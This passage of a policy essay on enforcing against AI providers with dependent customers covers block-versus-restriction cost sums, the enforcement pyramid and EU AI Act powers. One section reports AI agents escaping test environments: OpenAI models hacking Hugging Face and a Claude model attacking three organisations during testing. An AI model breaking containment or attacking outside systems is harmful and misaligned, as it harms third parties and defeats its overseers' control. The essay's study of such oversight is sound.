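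6. The regulator will answer urgent requests at any hour through a published telephone number and email address. A critical operator that gets no answer within 24 hours may use the model for a further seven days.
7. The provider and cloud hosts must notify their business customers within two days, and those customers must notify theirs within five. The regulator will announce any extension at least 30 days before the deadline it changes.

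The second clause uses existing records because an exemption is useless if nobody can tell who qualifies. Fixing the date at 31 May stops people from later opening a "business" account to keep access. The records will contain mistakes, such as omitting a small clinic whose doctors all use personal accounts, and the contact point in clause 6 is partly for such cases.

The third clause has a precedent in the American restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department required suppliers to get a licence before selling it American technology. Four days later the department issued a 90-day general licence that let them keep existing networks running and send security updates to phones already in use. It extended the licence until August 2020. Engineers will sometimes disagree about whether a change to an AI provider's service is a repair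 or an improvement, so the regulator needs a technician who can decide within a day or two.

A firm that has paid to adapt a closed model to its own work cannot export the adapted model, because the provider will not release the weights. It can export the examples it used and adapt another model with them. The dental software company can export its instructions and test messages, but some will contain patients' details, so it needs to encrypt them and check where the new supplier will store them.

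The safe harbour in clause 5 is meant to reduce q in the bank's formula, so that cloud hosts have less reason to cut everyone off on the first day. It protects only honest mistakes, so a host that knew an account was false could still face a penalty. The last sentence of the clause is there because Hegseth's announcement made customers doubt whether they could deal with Anthropic at all.

The seventh clause requires companies between the provider and the practice to pass the warning on, so that the practice gets most of three months' notice, which the Air Force's contractors did not get. It also discourages repeated short extensions like those that left Rusal's buyers unable to plan.

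These dates would be far too generous for a model that gives usable instructions for making a weapon, since a business customer could extract the instructions as easily as a consumer. The regulator could then make the exemption depend on a filter that refuses all questions on the subject, and reverse the default in clause 6 so that silence means no. The practice's assistant would still work with such a filter, but a chemical company's research tool probably would not.

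## Choosing, combining and lifting measures

Exemptions and notice make a ban less harmful, but a regulator should first check whether it needs a ban. The table compares the five types of measure for a provider whose customers already depend on it.

| Measure | Speed | Power to stop the breach | Collateral harm | Need for the provider's cooperation | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service blocking | Hours or days, but months if a court must approve it | High against casual users, low against determined ones; nearly complete if the provider withdraws a closed model | Highest | None for network and app-store blocks; essential for withdrawal | Access can return within hours, but some customers will have left |
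| Feature restriction | Days or weeks | High if the provider can separate the function and covers every route to it | Low, mostly on lawful users of the function | Essential | Easy |
| Licence conditions | Fast if the licence already contains them | High before release; afterwards it depends on the condition | Low, unless the regulator revokes the licence | Needed for reports, monitors and freezes on new customers | Easy, except after revocation |
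| Fines | Months or years | Indirect | Low, unless the provider fails or leaves the country | Needed to end the breach | Easy, by repaying the money |
| Executive liability | Often years | Indirect | Low, unless managers overcomply | Needed to end the breach | Hard, since nobody can give back a career or time in prison |

Network and app-store blocks are the only measures that work quickly without the provider's help, and they tend to be either easy to evade or harmful to bystanders. Almost all other measures require the provider to act. The regulator therefore needs to find out early whether the provider will comply, and can usually do so easily by ordering a feature restriction with a deadline of a few days.

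### The sums for one breach

Suppose the provider from the earlier example, whose customers would lose $219.7 million in a 28-day block, also offers a function that copies a person's voice from a short recording. It has broken the law by not checking whether that person agreed. Fraudsters use the copies to phone people's relatives and ask for money, which costs the victims $3 million a day, or $84 million over 28 days.

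The regulator estimates that a block would stop 90% of the fraud, as some fraudsters would get around it with VPNs. Switching off only voice copying would stop 80%, as fraudsters could still use the service's ordinary voices for some calls. This narrower measure would cost lawful users, such as audiobook publishers and people who have lost their voices to illness, $300,000 a day.

| Measure, for 28 days | Fraud prevented | Collateral harm | Fraud prevented minus collateral harm |
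|---|---|---|---|
| Feature restriction | $67.2m | $8.4m | $58.8m |
| Block | $75.6m | $219.7m | −$144.1m |
| Block that exempts critical operators | $75.6m | $161.2m | −$85.6m |

The last row shows a block that exempts hospitals and power companies, on the assumption that no fraudster gets in through their accounts. Even with that exemption, the block does more harm than it prevents.

A larger breach could reverse the ranking. If the fraud costs *b* million dollars a day, the full block beats the feature restriction when

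(0.9 × 28 × *b*) − 219.7 > (0.8 × 28 × *b*) − 8.4

which simplifies to 2.8*b* > 211.3, or a breach costing more than about $75 million a day. With critical operators exempt, the threshold is about $55 million.

Those thresholds are sensitive to error because they depend on the small gap between two guesses, 90% and 80%. Suppose the provider switches off voice copying in its app but forgets a second website, much as X's limits did not cover Grok's own site, and the restriction stops only 30% of the fraud. The threshold for a full block then falls from $75 million to under $13 million. If fraudsters evade the block more than the regulator assumed, and it stops only 75% of the fraud, the 80% restriction is the better choice however large the breach is.

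If a breach does $3 million of harm a day, none of this changes the choice between the restriction and the full block, because the block would do more harm than good even if the restriction stopped nothing. At $20 million a day, the choice depends entirely on whether the restriction stops 80% or 30% of the harm. A regulator facing a breach of that size should spend its first days testing the restriction, and a rough estimate of consumers' losses is enough.

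With 30 days' warning, the customers who would have found a substitute within five days have one before the block begins, which saves $40.5 million. But the fraud would cost $90 million in those 30 days. If the provider switches off voice copying during the notice period, the remaining fraud costs $18 million and lawful users of the function lose $9 million, a total of $27 million, which is less than the warning saves.

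Stopping the count at 28 days leaves out a possible benefit of the block. A provider that refuses to change anything may go on breaking the law for a year, and a block may persuade it to stop. The block with critical operators exempt costs customers $161.2 million and leaves $8.4 million of fraud, which together equal the harm from about 57 days of the breach. If the block were certain to bring a permanent fix, it would be worth imposing on a provider that would otherwise continue the breach for more than 57 days. With only an even chance of a fix, the threshold would be about 85 days. So a regulator can reasonably threaten a stubborn provider with a block, even though it would be foolish to impose one just to prevent a month's fraud.

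### Starting with persuasion

Most advice on combining measures goes back to the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made famous in 1992. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* contains an earlier drawing of it. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and at the top it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. The regulator moves back down as soon as the firm cooperates.

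The reasoning is that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and punishing them early makes them hostile. Others obey only when it is in their interest, and they will exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. The regulator can't tell the two kinds apart in advance, so it begins gently and chooses its next step based on the firm's response. Braithwaite also argued that a taller pyramid keeps more enforcement at the lower levels, since a firm facing a very severe last step has more reason to settle early. He had noticed that some Australian agencies with enormous powers hardly ever used them, but he admitted that his data on 96 agencies could not show whether those agencies got better results.

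The voice-copying example shows roughly what it costs to try the gentle step first. Suppose the regulator orders the feature restriction on the first day, finds after a week that the provider has ignored it, and gives two weeks' notice of a block that exempts critical operators. The fraud runs for 21 days before the block begins and costs $63 million. The block then costs customers $123.2 million, because those who could switch have already done so, and a further $8.4 million of fraud continues despite it. The total is $194.6 million, compared with $169.6 million if the regulator had imposed the same block on the first day.

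Trying the restriction first wastes $25 million if the provider refuses. If the provider obeys, the total cost is $25.2 million, which is $144.4 million less than the cost of an immediate block. Trying the restriction first therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the provider has more than about a 15% chance of obeying, and a company with an office and customers in the country is usually much more likely than that to obey.

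The pyramid needs one change for AI providers. Braithwaite's example puts fines and prosecution below closure, which suits customers, but a regulator that waits for a fine to work before escalating may wait years while the breach continues. It makes more sense to run two tracks from the first day. One track, the fine and any case against managers, addresses past conduct and moves at the speed of an ordinary investigation. The other, made up of the feature restriction, the freeze on new customers and the block, addresses the continuing breach and escalates within days or weeks. The Garante did something similar when it let ChatGPT resume service in April 2023 but continued the investigation that led to a fine.

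Some regulators have done well by starting strictly. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Starting strictly suits a newly released model, because few people depend on it, or a harm that nobody can undo. It works poorly for a model that thousands of firms have built on, because those firms would be harmed while the regulator found out whether the provider was willing to comply.

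### The European version

The EU's AI Act contains a ladder of this kind for general-purpose models. It begins with informal dialogues with the AI Office, which do not bind the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. The talks may often fall short. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that an official had found the larger providers hesitant to share information.

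The next step is a formal request for documents or information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can test the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*).

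When the European Commission tests a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the weights and for any access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder to prepare the model for the test.

The last step is *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission ask a provider to take steps to comply, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, these are requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

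Binding commitments are probably the best enforcement measure for dependent businesses, because the service keeps running while the provider fixes the fault. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares them to the promises that companies make to settle EU competition cases. He warns that if the first talks yield only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation. A commitment to "strengthen safeguards" would be as hard to enforce as the promises that got Grok unblocked in Southeast Asia.

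The Commission does not always have to take these steps in order. An evaluation normally requires either insufficient information or a systemic risk, and a request to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation. But Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission does not have to show that it tried something milder. The implementing regulation also lets it keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if the model risks serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no end date for that ban, whereas a British court must set one for every blocking order.

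### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission has publicly used only the information requests so far. It sent the first ones on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that these requests went to more than 30 providers.

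OpenAI and Anthropic are the harder test, because their AI agents broke out of testing environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

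OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked for more, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to use every enforcement measure available, up to fines and removal from the market. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

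Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal would be a strange remedy. The fault was in how the companies contained models under test, and withdrawing the public versions would not fix that. It could only work as pressure on the companies, and it would harm their customers. A binding commitment on containment, with outside inspections and a fine if an inspector finds a gap, would address the breach directly without disrupting the dental practice.

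It is uncertain whether the Commission can do that work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, about one for each company that received a request. Testing a model and negotiating precise commitments take many more people than sending letters or threatening recalls, so a small office may favor the mildest and most severe measures.

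### Reasons, hearings and appeals

A provider facing an EU measure has fairly good formal protection. Prighter's *Article 94* gives model providers the rights that other companies have under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

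Customers have no equivalent right. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds on a model can complain that the model's developer broke the rules. If its complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must hear it before deciding to close them without a fine. The dental software company could ask for enforcement, but has no right to be heard about an order that would cut it off. The dental practice can't use the channel because it doesn't build on a model. EU courts also seldom let anyone but the addressee of a decision challenge it. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets interested parties comment before a block and take part in the court case.

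A regulator can give customers a hearing without waiting for a new law. It could publish the draft measure for ten working days and invite comments on its dates, its exemptions and the losses it would cause. Excluding the question of whether the provider broke the law would keep the hearing from becoming a second trial. Most small firms will never see the notice, so the regulator should also ask a small-business association or a patients' group to speak for them. Providers will draft letters for their customers to send. That is legitimate, but the regulator should require each letter to disclose who wrote it, and should check a sample of the claimed losses. If the regulator has to act at once, it can hold the hearing within a week after the order.

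The written reasons should include the measures the regulator rejected, why it rejected them, and its low and high estimates of collateral harm. EU law already requires measures to be proportionate, which means they must be able to achieve their aim, go no further than necessary and not cause harm out of proportion to the benefit. A regulator that has done the calculations above has most of the evidence for that test. The Pentagon had no such record, and Judge Lin faulted it for not explaining which milder measures it had considered.

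Appeals against blocks have to move faster than appeals against fines. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on an AI provider, and if it takes two years, the provider can still get its money back with interest. The provider's customers can't get back a month of lost service, so a court should be able to suspend a block within days. Suspension shouldn't be automatic whenever the provider appeals, because the provider could then continue the breach just by appealing. A judge could instead restore access for existing customers and leave a ban on new ones in place until the hearing.

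### Signs that a measure is failing

Before a measure starts, the regulator should write down what it expects to see and when. For the voice-copying order, it could have testers try every week to copy volunteers' voices through the app, the website, the API and the cloud hosts. Banks can supply fraud figures, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the provider.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
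|---|---|---|
| Testers can still copy a voice by one route | The provider missed a route or moved the function to another product | Name the route in the order and start a daily penalty |
| Testers fail everywhere, but banks see as much fraud as before | Fraudsters have moved to another company's tool | Act against that tool, and reconsider the restriction |
| Cloud hosts drop the provider's other models | Overcompliance | Publish a clarification the same day |
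| Many firms call the emergency contact point | The exemptions leave out people who need them | Widen the exemptions |
| The provider stops work on the conditions for lifting | It is waiting for a court or a new government, or plans to leave | Warn customers and prepare the next step |

Reported fraud may rise just as the measure starts to work, because victims often report weeks after they paid and an announcement about voice fraud will prompt more of them to report it. Counting cases by payment date removes the effect of the delay. The effect of the extra reporting is harder to remove, which is a good reason to trust the weekly tests more than the fraud figures.

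Officials are most likely to ignore the second sign, because the provider is obeying and the order looks like a success. If fraudsters have changed tools, the restriction still costs lawful users $300,000 a day and prevents very little fraud.

### When to tighten and when to lift

EU law on products that must be accessible to disabled people already has a good rule for tightening measures. According to the text reproduced by Lawplayer, the authority first gives the company a reasonable period to correct the fault. It may order the company to withdraw the product only if the company fails to do so, and must then allow a further period for the withdrawal. An AI order could set similar steps with dates. For example, it could require the provider to turn off voice copying by Friday, schedule a test for the following week, and provide for notice of a block if the test fails.

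Announcing the steps in advance commits the regulator to taking them, because failing to carry out one threat makes the next less credible. But an automatic step can be unwarranted, for example when the provider misses the required standard by one request out of 3,000 and fixes the fault that evening. The regulator should be able to skip a step as long as it publishes its reasons.

EU rules on medical devices offer a useful model for lifting measures. *Article 99 good administrative practice* requires the authority to withdraw or amend a measure immediately once the company shows that it has fixed the problem and the device complies. Article 93 of the AI Act has no such clause, so whoever drafts a withdrawal under it should add one, with deadlines for both the regulator and the provider. Even with critical operators exempt, the block in the example costs customers $4.4 million a day after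 those who can switch quickly have done so, and a ten-day wait for a test result would cost them $44 million.

If the regulator doesn't answer in time, the block could lapse while the feature restriction stays. But if the model might help someone make a weapon, the block should continue until the regulator is satisfied.

Lifting a measure in stages lets the regulator catch a bad fix before it does much damage. Existing business customers could return first, since the provider knows who they are, then consumers, then new accounts. The regulator should also keep the power to act again. The Commission's implementing regulation lets it reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission closed the case on false or incomplete information, or if the risk changes significantly. Customers will want to know this, because a firm deciding whether to return needs to judge how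 likely a second interruption is.

### Providers too important to block

All of this assumes that the last step is believable. Braithwaite pointed out that a regulator whose only real power is to withdraw a licence often cannot use it. His example was taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for anything short of an extraordinary offence. It could be just as hard to shut down an AI provider that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on, and the provider would know that.

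A provider that locks customers in can break the law more seriously before a full block becomes the better measure. Suppose the number of businesses in the example doubles to 40,000, and the provider makes leaving so hard that 60% of them, instead of 40%, still have no substitute after five days. The harm from a 28-day block rises from $219.7 million to $453.7 million. The fraud would then have to cost about $159 million a day, instead of $75 million, before a full block beat the feature restriction.

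Earlier cases partly support the worry that dependence shields a provider from enforcement. The United States eased its ban on ZTE within three months and its measures against Rusal within 17 days, once it saw the harm to others. Yet ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board, and Oleg Deripaska gave up control of Rusal. Dependence protected the companies' operations more than the people in charge. As dependence on a provider grows, a regulator can therefore rely more on fines, money in escrow, monitors and managers' personal liability. It can also bar the provider from taking new customers, which keeps dependence from growing.

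The other remedy is to make it easier for customers to leave a provider. A portability duty would let them download their data in a common format at any time, not only when a regulator withdraws the model. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers move, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. Portability has limits, because instructions written for one model often work badly on another.

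Critical operators could also be required to keep a backup supplier. EU law already requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for the technology companies that support their critical functions. If 80% of the 50 operators in the example had a tested backup from the first day, their total losses in a 28-day block would fall from $58.5 million to $14 million, an average saving of $890,000 per operator. But if the chance of such a block is 2% a year, the expected saving is only $17,800 a year per operator, and a tested backup could easily cost more.

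Operators will therefore often go without a backup unless required to have one. The case for requiring it depends on benefits that operators leave out of their own calculations, such as patient safety and making the regulator's threat believable again. A backup also helps in ordinary outages, as long as it does not share a model or cloud host with the main supplier.

A more drastic option is to take over the provider and keep it running. Braithwaite listed the Australian central bank's power to take over banks among the strongest powers that any regulator had, and depositors can keep using a bank after its managers have gone. A law could let a court appoint a temporary administrator for an AI provider, who would keep the existing model available, stop the breach and make no new releases. The administrator would need engineers who understand the system, and they might resign. The owners would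 probably sue. A takeover could not work against a foreign provider that keeps its weights and staff at home, so a country that relies on one has to make sure its hospitals and businesses have an alternative.
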